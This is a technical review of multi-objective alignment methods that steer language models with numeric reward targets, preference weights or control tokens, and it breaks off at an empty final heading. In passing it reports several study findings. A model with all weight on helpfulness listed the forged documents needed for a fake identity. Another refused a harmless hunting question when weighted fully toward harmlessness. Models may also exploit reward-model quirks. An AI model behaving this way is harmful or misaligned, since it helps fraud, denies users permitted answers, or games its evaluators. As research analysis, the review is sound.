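# Discrete control tokens and numeric reward conditioning in multi-objective alignment of language models

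## Steering one model between several objectives

Multi-objective alignment trains language models to pursue conflicting goals, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It aims for a model that can balance these goals differently for different users, whereas ordinary alignment trains a model towards one fixed idea of a good answer. A short signal in the prompt usually sets the balance. The signal may consist of numbers or a control token, which is a discrete label that the model learns to associate with a kind of response. Researchers have tried both, but it is still unknown whether tokens can do everything that numbers do.

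Suppose Ada and Ben both ask an assistant, "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" Ada wants a joke and Ben wants plain advice. The assistant cannot serve them both unless each prompt also indicates which kind of answer the user wants.

### Reward vectors, weights and the Pareto front

To train for humour, a developer first needs a way to measure it. The standard tool is a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually fit it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with a human judgement of which response is better. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value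 between 0 and 1. The objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it rises as the preferred response's score increases relative to the other's.

Raw reward scores have no natural zero or unit, so *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales each reward to have mean zero and standard deviation one over its dataset. On that scale, a humour score of −0.8 means the response is somewhat less funny than average.

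Scoring one response with several reward models gives a reward vector, with one score per objective. These scores approximate how people would judge the response, sometimes poorly. He et al. concede that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than the scores they report, and the same is true of most experiments in this field.

The table shows invented reward vectors for five answers to the wine question, along with weighted sums of the two scores.

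| Response | Humour | Helpfulness | Ada's sum (0.8, 0.2) | Even sum (0.5, 0.5) | Ben's sum (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pour on the rest of the bottle and call it tie-dye" | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.04 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Short instructions, jokes throughout | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Fuller instructions, one pun at the end | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Plain step-by-step instructions | −0.8 | 1.4 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
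| A vague apology | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.50 |

The pairs in brackets are preference weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent how much each objective matters to a user. Ada puts 0.8 on humour and 0.2 on helpfulness, so the tie-dye joke scores highest. Ben reverses the weights and gets the plain instructions. In training, the same weighted sum becomes the goal for the whole model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective for weights w as the weighted sum of the average rewards minus a regularisation term, commonly a penalty on drifting too far from the model that training started with.

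Nobody should pick the vague apology, whatever their weights, because the plain instructions beat it on both counts. Each of the other four answers has no such rival. Together they make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. (In published plots each point on the front is usually a model's average over many prompts, not a single answer.)

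The answer with one pun at the end is on the front, but no choice of weights selects it. The answer with jokes throughout scores higher than it when the weight on humour is above 0.25, and the plain instructions score higher than it when that weight is below about 0.47, so one or the other always beats it. He and colleagues note that weighted sums often miss solutions where the front is not convex (where it bends inwards). Someone who wants the funniest answer with a helpfulness of at least 0.6 would choose the one with the pun. That rule is a utility function, meaning any function that turns a reward vector into a single number, higher for outcomes the user prefers. "Preference profile" is a broader term for a particular way of trading off objectives, whether it is described by weights, a target reward vector or a utility function.

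Weights are also hard to choose. Kim and colleagues point out that a user who thinks helpfulness matters three times as much as harmlessness may set weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model that doesn't behave as they intended.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B to follow weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals such as deer, ducks and elk. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. The size of the trade-off depends on the pair of objectives, though. When Lee and colleagues tried summaries, scored for quality and for faithfulness to the original post, the two reward models' scores were nearly independent, so there was little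 trade-off between the objectives.

### Why one model should serve many profiles

The direct way to satisfy Ada and Ben is to train a model for each of them. A developer fixes each objective's weight and runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The model writes responses, the reward models score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A third user with different weights needs another run. If weights move in steps of a tenth, two objectives allow 11 combinations, three allow 66 and four allow 286. Kim and colleagues add that storing and serving all those models is also expensive.

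Yang and colleagues report that separate reinforcement learning of Llama-2 7B for five sets of weights took 1,477.1 GPU hours. Training a single model conditioned on its prompt took between 54.0 and 153.2 GPU hours, depending on how many rounds of extra self-generated data they used. On a different dataset, Lee and colleagues report 101.94 GPU hours for eleven separate runs and 8.95 for their single model.

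The total hours for separate training differ by more than a factor of ten between the two papers, so the figures from one do not carry over to the other. The papers also save time for different reasons. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a separate run required about 9.3 hours, nearly the same as the one conditioned model, so they saved time by training once instead of eleven times. Yang and colleagues' separate runs required roughly 295 hours each, and their single model required fewer hours than even one of those runs because they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training. In both papers, the researchers who proposed the single-model method also ran the baseline, but a gap this large would remain even if they had tuned the baseline fairly carelessly.

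Rewarded Soups, an intermediate approach that both papers use as a baseline, trains one model per objective and then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. This took 622.7 GPU hours in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

Conditional fine-tuning is the supervised route to a single model. It starts from prompts with responses already attached, good and bad alike. The reward models score each response, and a script writes a label describing those scores into the prompt. The model then trains to reproduce the response given the labelled prompt, by minimising

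−Σ log π(y_i | x, c, y_<i),

where π is the probability the model assigns, c is the label, y_i is the next piece of the response and y_<i is everything in the response before it. The tie-dye joke would enter training under a label such as "humour 1.6, helpfulness −1.2", and the plain instructions under "humour −0.8, helpfulness 1.4". Since the prompt alone leaves open which of the two answers comes next, a model that makes use of the label predicts better, and training favours it. When Ada asks her question later, the developer runs the process backwards: write in the label that a joke would have had, and let the model produce the kind of response that went with it.

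The method teaches the model to sort the responses in its data by label, but nothing in the loss trains it to write better jokes than those in the data. Lee and colleagues, and He and colleagues, therefore keep reinforcement learning and borrow only the label. They write the objectives' weights into the prompt and reward the model according to those weights.

Numeric conditioning, which steers a model with numbers in the prompt, has two versions that are easy to confuse. A value of 0.8 for humour can be a preference weight, which represents how much Ada cares about humour, or a target reward, which represents how funny the answer should be.

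### What a label looks like to the model

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in a table that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. When a word is not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer represents it with smaller pieces, which may mean little by themselves. *Token Distillation* (2025) gives the example of "palatable", which can be split into "pal", "at" and "able".

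Tokenizers also split numbers. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports that Llama-2 has a separate token for every digit, whereas GPT-4 and Llama-3 group up to three digits into one. The "80" in an instruction to be 80 per cent funny is therefore two tokens for Llama-2 and one for Llama-3. The difference matters little for scores with one digit on each side of the decimal point, because they have no adjacent digits to group. Both schemes typically split "−0.8" into a minus sign, a zero, a point and an eight.

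The four tokens in "−0.8" all appear in other contexts too. The "8", for example, is also used in 1.8, in prices and in dates, and its pretrained embedding reflects all those uses. The labels "−0.8" and "−0.7" share three of their four tokens, which may lead the model to treat them similarly even before it is trained on the labels. But "−0.8" also shares three tokens with "0.8", although the two are used to request opposite things.

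A new control token has no such related tokens. The developer adds it to the vocabulary with a new embedding, and it stands either for one level of one objective, such as "humour, top fifth" (a level token), or for a whole preference profile, such as Ada's (a profile token). The new embedding usually starts as the average of all existing embeddings. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this puts every new token at exactly the same point, so fine-tuning has to separate them. In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning separated them only partly, and the new embeddings stayed crowded into few directions. Those experiments added thousands of tokens for items to recommend, however, while a steering scheme may need only ten.

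Not everything called a token is one in this strict sense. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) write their "symbolic token" as a text marker followed by an index number, and do not say whether they added it to the vocabulary. If they did not, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary pieces, including a digit.

Numeric rewards and control tokens both reach the model as short strings of discrete symbols, so a number in a prompt is not a continuous control. The two differ in whether their labels share parts, such as digits, and whether those parts have an inherent order.

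### What a substitute would have to match

Control tokens could replace numbers for Ada and Ben if they did as well on four counts:

- Separation: different labels give different behaviour.
- Order: a label that asks for more of something gets more of it.
- Accuracy: the response reaches the level that the label stands for.
- Coverage: profiles that were absent from training work too.

A method can do well on one of these and poorly on another. He and colleagues measured separation as the average distance between the reward outcomes that different weights produced, and order with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they agree completely. On humour against helpfulness, the model built with Yang and colleagues' recipe had a wider spread than Rewarded Soups (1.260 against 1.005) but a worse order (0.78 against 1.00). Eleven sets of weights make 55 pairs,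 so a tau of 0.78 means that about six pairs were in the wrong order, and Ada could ask for a little more humour and get less.

Accuracy is a stricter test than order, since a model can respond in the right direction every time and still overshoot. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) defines steerability by the distance between the requested outcome and the delivered one. It divides this error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction, and side effects, which are changes in something the user didn't mention, as when Ben asks for fewer jokes and also gets a shorter answer. Side effects were common even in strong models and persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at reducing the error. The test suits target rewards better than weights, because a weight of 0.8 doesn't specify a score to compare the response against. With weights,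 one can only check whether another response would have served a user with those weights better.

Coverage is the hardest of the four for tokens. If training used weights in tenths and Ben asks for 0.35, the model hasn't seen that string but has seen its pieces. A profile token that never appeared in training has only its starting value and can't be built from the others. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on eleven sets of weights in tenths led to no obvious loss on unseen sets, but the eleven included both extremes, so every test fell between trained points. Kim and colleagues prove that, for weighted sums, a finite set of well-chosen models contains a near-optimal one for every possible set of weights, which suggests that a finite list of labels could cover much of the range. However, their proof is about separate models, not labels in one model's prompt, and their upper bound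 on the size of the set grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

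## Writing target rewards or weights into the prompt

A response's own reward vector is the easiest numeric label to obtain, because the reward models have to compute it anyway. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this label, and several later papers use RiC as their numeric baseline. Few users know which scores they want, so RiC needs a rule to convert preference weights into target rewards. Other methods write the weights directly into the prompt.

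### How Rewards-in-Context trains a model

RiC begins with conditional fine-tuning. It appends each response's normalised scores, rounded to one decimal place, to the prompt. A short marker for the objective, such as "helpful score", precedes each score.

A number from −4 to 4 written to one decimal place has 81 possible values, so two objectives have 6,561 possible pairs. The label therefore still comes from a finite list, though a long one.

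RiC learns from good and bad responses alike, but the good ones are scarce. In the dialogue dataset that Yang and colleagues used, most responses sit near the average on both objectives and very few lie near the Pareto front, where users will want the model to operate. RiC fills that gap with responses the model writes itself. One round goes like this:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from the training set. Give each one the maximum target on every objective except one, and a random target on the one left over.
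2. Let the model respond to each labelled prompt.
3. Score the responses, and discard any response that is at or below a threshold on all objectives at once. The threshold is the 0.7 quantile, the value that 70 per cent of scores do not exceed.
4. Label the surviving responses with the scores they actually obtained, add some of the original data (half as many examples, filtered the same way), and fine-tune for another 4,000 steps.

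The filter is lenient because a response needs to exceed the threshold on only one objective. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 0.7 quantile is about 0.52 on the normalised scale. Of the five answers to the wine question, the tie-dye joke and the answer with jokes throughout pass on humour, and the other two sets of instructions pass on helpfulness, so the filter removes only the vague apology. With two independent objectives, it would remove 49 per cent of responses (0.7 × 0.7).

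The relabelling in step 4 keeps the training data accurate. Suppose the prompt requests 4.0 on both humour and helpfulness, but the model's response scores 1.1 and 0.9. The response enters the training data labelled "1.1, 0.9", so the model doesn't learn to associate a middling response with perfect scores.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the procedure and found that most of the improvement came from training on new responses. The filter added a little more. Mixing in the original data made no significant difference to the scores, though Yang and colleagues suggest that it can keep the model from drifting too far.

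### From weights to target rewards

Ada's weights are 0.8 on humour and 0.2 on helpfulness, and the RiC prompt has no place for them. The obvious conversion is linear: take each weight as a fraction of the objective's range, so that

R_i = w_i × (max_i − min_i) + min_i.

Yang and colleagues set the range by drawing 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and taking the smallest and largest, generally around −4 and 4. This prevents a single outlier score in the dataset from determining the scale.

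They derived a different rule from an optimisation problem. Let z_i be the target's position in its range, with 0 at the minimum and 1 at the maximum. The problem is to choose the z_i that maximise

Σ w_i z_i, subject to (Σ z_i^p)^(1/p) ≤ 1,

with the more important objectives getting the higher positions. The constraint is an assumption about the trade-off, and p determines how severe that trade-off is. When p = 2, two objectives have to stay inside a quarter circle, and the best choice is z_i = w_i / √(Σ w_j²). When p is infinite, the constraint only requires each z_i to be at most 1. The objectives no longer compete, and the solution is the maximum on everything, whatever the weights.

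Such a rule would give Ada and Ben identical prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore modified it by hand. With N objectives, their version for p = ∞ is

R_i = max_i if w_i ≥ 1/N, and otherwise R_i = N w_i × (max_i − min_i) + min_i.

Suppose targets range from −4 to 4, and Ada gives humour a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.2. Her humour weight is above one half, so her humour target is the maximum, 4.0. Her helpfulness target is 2 × 0.2 × 8 − 4 = −0.8. The linear rule gives lower targets for both: 0.8 × 8 − 4 = 2.4 for humour and 0.2 × 8 − 4 = −2.4 for helpfulness. The table also covers p = 2 and two other sets of weights.

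| Weights (humour, helpfulness) | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4, −2.4 | 3.8, −2.1 | 4.0, −0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4.0, 4.0 |

In the experiments, the linear rule did worse than both alternatives, which performed very similarly. The bottom row suggests that this is because the linear rule gives a user who wants humour and helpfulness equally a label for a response that is average on both, and a model that follows the label well will produce such a response. Yang and colleagues chose p = ∞ because it was simpler.

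Under all three rules, a weight of zero on helpfulness sets the helpfulness target to −4.0, the least helpful response on the scale, even though the weight means only that the user doesn't care about helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With all the weight on harmlessness, the label set helpfulness to its minimum, and the model gave a harmless but useless response, saying that it didn't understand the question. With all the weight on helpfulness, the label set harmlessness to its minimum, and the model listed the forged documents the user would need. The paper's impact statement acknowledges that malicious users could deliberately set harmful target rewards, and recommends extra checks and filters.

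### Results on Llama-2 7B

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, using two text tasks. The first was dialogue, with 160,000 prompts and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The second was summarising Reddit posts in one sentence. One reward model scored the summary's faithfulness to the post, and two others, trained on different datasets, predicted how much people would like the summary. The reward models were small even for the time, and those for harmlessness and helpfulness used GPT-2 large.

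The researchers compared RiC mainly with two baselines: reinforcement learning run separately for each set of weights, and Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of single-objective models. Reinforcement learning took so much compute that they ran it for only five sets of weights per pair of objectives, while RiC and Rewarded Soups covered the full range in steps of 0.1. They plotted each model's average rewards on 2,000 test prompts at each setting, treating curves farther out as better.

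On all four pairs of objectives tested, RiC's curve lay outside those of both baselines, reinforcement learning and Rewarded Soups. Reinforcement learning beat Rewarded Soups. With three objectives, RiC gave the most balanced scores at equal weights, and its results stayed closer to the front than those of Rewarded Soups as the weights varied. Among models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better.

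One explanation for RiC's lead on summaries has little to do with numeric labels. RiC started from the original Llama-2, which already wrote faithful summaries. The reinforcement learning baselines started from a version fine-tuned on preferred summaries, which made its summaries more likeable but less faithful, and reinforcement learning did not restore the lost faithfulness. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC's gain came from this difference, so the comparison partly reflects the choice of starting model. The same reward models also produced the training labels and scored the test outputs, so a model that had learned to exploit their quirks would have scored well too.

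Two rounds of self-generated data account for about two thirds of RiC's 153.2 GPU hours on the dialogue task. The total is about a tenth of what separate reinforcement learning required. Only one pair of objectives in each text task received the extra rounds. For the other pairs, such as humour and helpfulness, the initial training alone produced satisfactory results.

RiC failed in one setting, where the objectives were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two general quality scores with a correlation of 0.60, and then the length and reading difficulty of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear Pareto front. They suspect that the model learned the correlation and mostly followed one score while ignoring the other. If two scores nearly always rise and fall together in training, the model can fit the data almost as well using only one, and it sees few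 examples where they differ. Because this problem comes from the data, level tokens made from the same scores would have it too.

### Weights and directions in place of scores

A reward vector describes a single response, but choosing a response to suit a set of weights requires comparing it with others. The tie-dye joke scores 1.6 on humour whatever the alternatives are, but it is the best answer for Ada only because the other four have lower weighted sums. A developer who wants to put weights in the prompt therefore needs several responses to each question and a training method that favours the best one for the given weights.

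*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents Directional Preference Alignment, a method that writes a preference into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The preference is represented as a direction, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. As with weights, the goal is to maximise the sum of each number times its reward, but the numbers in a direction can be negative. This suits the paper's two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity, because reward models tend to favour long answers and many users would like shorter ones.

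Suppose one answer scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, and a shorter one scores 60 and 35 (these scores are invented, but the paper uses a scale of 0 to 100). The direction (1, 0) counts only helpfulness, so the longer answer ranks higher, 70 to 60. Under (0.8, −0.6), which also penalizes verbosity, the longer answer gets 56 − 36 = 20 and the shorter one gets 48 − 21 = 27, so the shorter one ranks higher.

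For each training prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled five directions and had the model write 16 responses for each. They kept the response with the highest sum for each direction, then fine-tuned the model on the kept responses with the direction in the prompt. They did this for four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. The starting model had not been trained to follow directions, so they generated the first round's responses with SteerLM, a 2023 method that fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with target scores, much as RiC does.

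The directional model was trained from a version of Mistral-7B and compared with SteerLM and with Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The paper's own reward model scored responses to 2,000 validation prompts. From the first round onwards, the directional model scored higher on helpfulness than both of the others at any level of verbosity, and each later round improved this trade-off further.

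The directional model's advantage was smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with reference answers. The model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences between their reward model and GPT-4-turbo. Four rounds of selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses should help most when the reward model used for selection is also used for evaluation.

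The directional model's win over SteerLM is weak evidence that directions make better labels than target scores, because the two models were also trained differently. SteerLM had only supervised training on existing responses, while the directional model also went through repeated rounds of sampling and selection. Separating the effect of the labels from the effect of the training would require giving the same rounds to a model with target scores in its prompt.

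Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, came closer to an even contest. Their method, MO-ODPO, puts ordinary preference weights in the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, next to the name of each objective. At each step, a program draws random weights and the model writes two responses. The reward models, which don't see the weights, score both responses, and the weighted sums decide which is preferred. The model then updates to reduce the DPO loss

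−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x′) / π₀(y₊ | x′)] − β log [π(y₋ | x′) / π₀(y₋ | x′)] ).

Here x′ is the prompt with its weights, y₊ the preferred response, y₋ the other one, π the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β a constant that controls how far π may diverge from π₀. The same pair of answers can train the model in opposite directions, depending on the weights in the prompt. With Ada's weights, the update favours the joke over the plain instructions, and with Ben's it does the reverse.

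Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on dialogue (helpfulness against harmlessness) and summarization, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. They gave each method roughly equal computing time and tested eleven sets of weights. MO-ODPO's Pareto front lay outside those of RiC, Rewarded Soups and reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt, and its eleven points were evenly spaced. A version of Rewarded Soups built from DPO-trained models scored higher at the two extremes but gave a worse trade-off in between.

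After one pass through the summarization data, RiC had a well-spread Pareto front, but it then stopped improving. MO-ODPO's front was narrow but higher after one pass, and it widened with further training. Gupta and colleagues think RiC may have plateaued because of the nature of supervised fine-tuning. This fits the difference in training, since RiC learns to sort responses, including its own filtered ones, while MO-ODPO keeps comparing newly generated responses.

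Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 pairs of responses, with the objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2 in either order. A method won a prompt only if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, and if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the baselines. The gap was smallest against reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt, which suggests that a good part of MO-ODPO's success comes from putting the weights in the prompt.

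However, putting weights in the prompt does not ensure that the model uses them. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on which weights they sampled during training. On dialogue, when they sampled mostly extreme weights, the model became either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. On summarization, when they sampled mostly balanced weights, the model gave much the same kind of summary whatever weights the prompt contained. A suitable sampling distribution prevented both failures, but the best one differed between the tasks. Developers using profile tokens would face the same choice, since they have to decide how often each token appears in training.

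With two objectives and weights in tenths, MO-ODPO has eleven possible labels. Eleven profile tokens could represent the same preferences. At this resolution, any advantage of numeric labels must therefore come from how they are written or from using weights not seen in training.

Weights in the prompt are still used. He et al. (2026) combined them with reinforcement learning and added an output to the network for each objective. Each output estimates the future reward on that objective alone, so the training algorithm can balance the objectives instead of using only their total reward.

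### Targets that no response can reach

Wang and colleagues chose directions over target scores mainly because users can request combinations of scores that no response can achieve. Their example is a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1, which may be impossible because a very short text may not summarise the play well. The model saw no examples of such combinations in training, so its response may be uncontrolled.

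Whether a model can reach a target depends on the prompt. To test SteerLM, Wang and colleagues paired each of five verbosity levels with the highest helpfulness score found at that level in the dataset. Each pair of scores therefore came from a real response to some prompt, but it may have been unreachable for most other prompts, which would have put SteerLM at a disadvantage in the comparison.

RiC's own rule sets more extreme targets. At equal weights, the p = ∞ version sets a target of 4.0 on both objectives, four standard deviations above the mean. If scores were normal and independent, about five responses in 160,000 would reach 4.0 on a given objective, and practically none would reach it on both. The p = 2 version sets a target of 1.7 on both, which about 300 of the 160,000 would reach. If the objectives conflicted, even fewer responses would reach both targets under either version.

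The two versions nevertheless performed very similarly. The impossible target did no visible harm on those tasks, perhaps because a model that has learned to associate higher numbers with better responses still does so when the number is too high to reach. However, the plotted results are averages over 2,000 prompts and would not show whether a few responses had gone badly wrong.

For the wine question, the impossible request would combine the humour score of the tie-dye joke, 1.6, with the helpfulness score of the plain instructions, 1.4. Of the five answers, the one with jokes throughout comes closest to those scores and would be a sensible compromise. But conditional fine-tuning has no rule for picking the closest match. The model could just as well follow the humour target and ignore the helpfulness target, as RiC seemed to do with correlated objectives.

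Weights avoid this difficulty, because some response always has the highest weighted sum, even if it isn't very good. But weights can't select every possible response, whereas target rewards can specify any outcome, including impossible ones. For example, no weights select the wine answer with one pun at the end, but a target of 0.0 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness describes it exactly. A profile token could stand for either weights or target rewards, depending on how the developer chooses the responses that go with it.

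Unreachable targets can also distort comparisons between methods. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind RiC, trained a second model to rewrite a first model's responses to improve them on objectives described in words. One of their baselines was a version of RiC on Llama-2-Chat 7B. For each dialogue prompt, they set every target to its maximum in the training data (4.19 for harmlessness, 3.03 for helpfulness and 1.58 for humour). On UltraFeedback, which scores responses from 1 to 5 for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, they requested 5 on all four. They gave the same maximum targets to a second baseline, which used preference optimisation with reward numbers in the prompt.

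GPT-4 compared the responses with those in the datasets. On dialogue, the RiC baseline won 72.7 per cent of comparisons on average and the 7-billion-parameter rewriter won 80.8 per cent. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 31.5 and 49.8 per cent. Impossible targets may have hurt the RiC baseline on dialogue, where harmlessness, helpfulness and humour can conflict. But they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the baseline trailed by more on UltraFeedback, where a single good answer could plausibly score five on all four measures. The rewriter also had the advantage of receiving a finished response to improve.

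Yang, Liu and colleagues also did not vary the numbers to see whether the responses changed accordingly, so their result covers only one extreme setting of a numeric label. A stronger numeric baseline would have included RiC's rounds of self-generated data and used target scores that good responses to similar prompts had obtained.

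## Whether models misread the numbers, and ways to avoid text

The main argument for control tokens is that language models handle numbers badly. Cheng and colleagues make this argument in the first version of their UC-MOA paper, with the example that a model may fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. They infer that RiC can't steer precisely. UC-MOA keeps reward values out of the prompt. A program picks whichever of about ten utility functions best fits the user, and the model receives only a marker with that function's index. In the paper's worked example the index is a letter, so the marker contains no digits.

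### What the 9.11 example shows

Models probably judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 because 11 is larger than 8 as a whole number, and because chapter 9.11 of a manual comes after chapter 9.8. But this confusion requires two numbers that differ in how many decimal places they have, and RiC rounds every score to one decimal place. The model also never has to compare numbers in RiC. The prompt gives one target per objective, and the rule that converts weights into targets runs outside the model, as does UC-MOA's choice of utility function. Cheng and colleagues also support the example with fairly old evidence, *Number Cookbook* from 2024.

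Fine-tuning in RiC has to teach the model which kinds of response go with which strings. A model could memorise this for each objective's 81 possible strings without learning that 1.2 is more than 0.8. In use, when weights move in tenths and targets range from −4 to 4, the conversion rule that Yang and colleagues chose gives only six values: −4.0, −2.4, −0.8, 0.8, 2.4 and 4.0. Neighbouring values are 1.6 apart, so the model never has to distinguish 2.4 from 2.5.

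These six values happen to test one kind of misreading, because they form three pairs that differ only in the minus sign. If a model ignored the sign, a user who wanted only humour, one who wanted only helpfulness and one who wanted both equally would all get the same kind of response. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by He and colleagues, RiC's outcomes were widely spread, so the models evidently used the sign. Those experiments don't show whether a model could also distinguish 2.4 from 2.5.

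None of the seven experiments listed in the UC-MOA paper isolates the effect of misreading numbers. They cover Pareto fronts, training time, the value of extra self-generated data, consistency with the requested utility function, the number of functions, their shape, and two measures of how outcomes are distributed. Isolating the effect would require training the same model twice on the same data and changing only how the label is written, but UC-MOA also changes what the label stands for. The paper reports a better Pareto front for UC-MOA than for Rewarded Soups, which has no numbers in its prompt, so UC-MOA must have some other advantage. That advantage could also explain its lead over RiC.

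### Misreading, missing examples and losing count

Suppose Ben asks for a humour score of −2.4 and gets a response that scores −1.0. At least three faults could cause this, and they leave different traces:

- Misreading: the model treats the string as if it were another number. Errors depend on how the target is written, and a different notation should reduce them.
- Missing examples: the training data had few responses near the target. Errors depend on the data, whatever the label looks like.
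- Losing count: the model has the right amount in view but can't produce it, or can't measure it while writing. Errors depend on the quantity requested.

Only the first fault is an argument for tokens. The second is easy to find in RiC's data. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 6,400 of 160,000 responses round to 0.0, but only about seven round to 3.7. A token for 3.7 would have the same seven examples, and the model might learn it less well than the number because it shares no digits with neighbouring labels. Merging neighbouring levels would give each token more examples, but coarser rounding would do the same for numeric labels.

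Reward scores are poorly suited to telling these faults apart, because the reward models that measure the outcome are themselves imprecise. Reading level and length work better because a short program can compute both, so researchers can compare the request with the result exactly.

### Targets for reading level

Hubarava and Gao (2026), in *Taming CATS*, fine-tuned models to simplify text to a requested reading level or length. Their labels consist of a metric, an equals sign and a value in angle brackets, such as FKGL=4.0. They call these labels discrete control tokens, but a label that spells out its value in digits is a form of numeric conditioning. FKGL is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs:

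FKGL = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The training targets came from the reference simplifications, much as RiC's labels come from the responses. Hubarava and Gao trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate training run for each metric. They measured control by mean absolute error, the average distance between the requested and delivered values. The table gives this error for two of the models. The length ratio is the number of characters in the output divided by the number in the source.

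| Dataset | Grade level, Qwen3-8B | Grade level, Llama-3.2-1B | Length ratio, Qwen3-8B | Length ratio, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPA (public administration, sentences) | 1.03 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| WikiLarge (encyclopedia, sentences) | 2.24 | 4.25 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Med-EASI (medicine, sentences) | 2.34 | 3.96 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Newsela (news, whole articles) | 2.35 | 2.51 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

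Qwen3-8B missed by about one grade on SimPA and by more than two on the other datasets, although the labels had the same format in all of them. If misreading the numbers were the main cause, the errors should be more similar across datasets. Model size made little difference within the Qwen3 family. On SimPA, the models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all had errors between 1.03 and 1.22. This comparison is rough because the researchers updated all the parameters of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the larger ones.

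A single sentence can't hit every target grade, so an error of one grade is less serious than it sounds. In one of the paper's examples, "Under optimal conditions, it can destroy an entire orchard in a single growing season" scores 12.3, while the human simplification, which opens with "If the conditions are right", scores 9.5. In a 14-word sentence, adding or removing one syllable changes the grade by 0.84 (11.8 divided by 14). A model could interpret a target of 10.0 correctly and still miss it because no natural wording scores 10.0.

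A model can get a low error without using the label. In the three sentence-level datasets, the simple version is usually about as long as the original, so a model that always kept the length the same would do well. The error of 0.04 on SimPA is therefore weaker evidence of control than it seems. On Newsela, where the length ratio varies more, the same model's error was 0.27.

Hubarava and Gao conclude that the models learned to control reading level more reliably than length because the training data vary more in reading level. They acknowledge that the two errors can't be compared directly, since reading level is measured as a grade and length as a ratio. Their explanation concerns missing examples, so it would apply equally to control tokens trained on the same sentences.

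They also tried removing training pairs in which the simple version was no easier to read than the original, which cut the datasets by 10 to 30 per cent. With the label format unchanged, Qwen3-8B's grade-level error on SimPA rose from 1.03 to 2.57. They suspect that the filter removed useful variety or left too little data. The filter also removed test pairs on which copying the source would have scored well, which may explain some of the increase.

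Small models may misread the numbers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B reduced its grade-level error on SimPA and Newsela by a little under 0.4 but increased it on Med-EASI and WikiLarge by more than 0.5. The model had not reliably learned to match the number to a reading level, and the experiments don't show whether the use of digits caused this. Retraining it with a separate token for each grade would help to find out.

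### Targets for length

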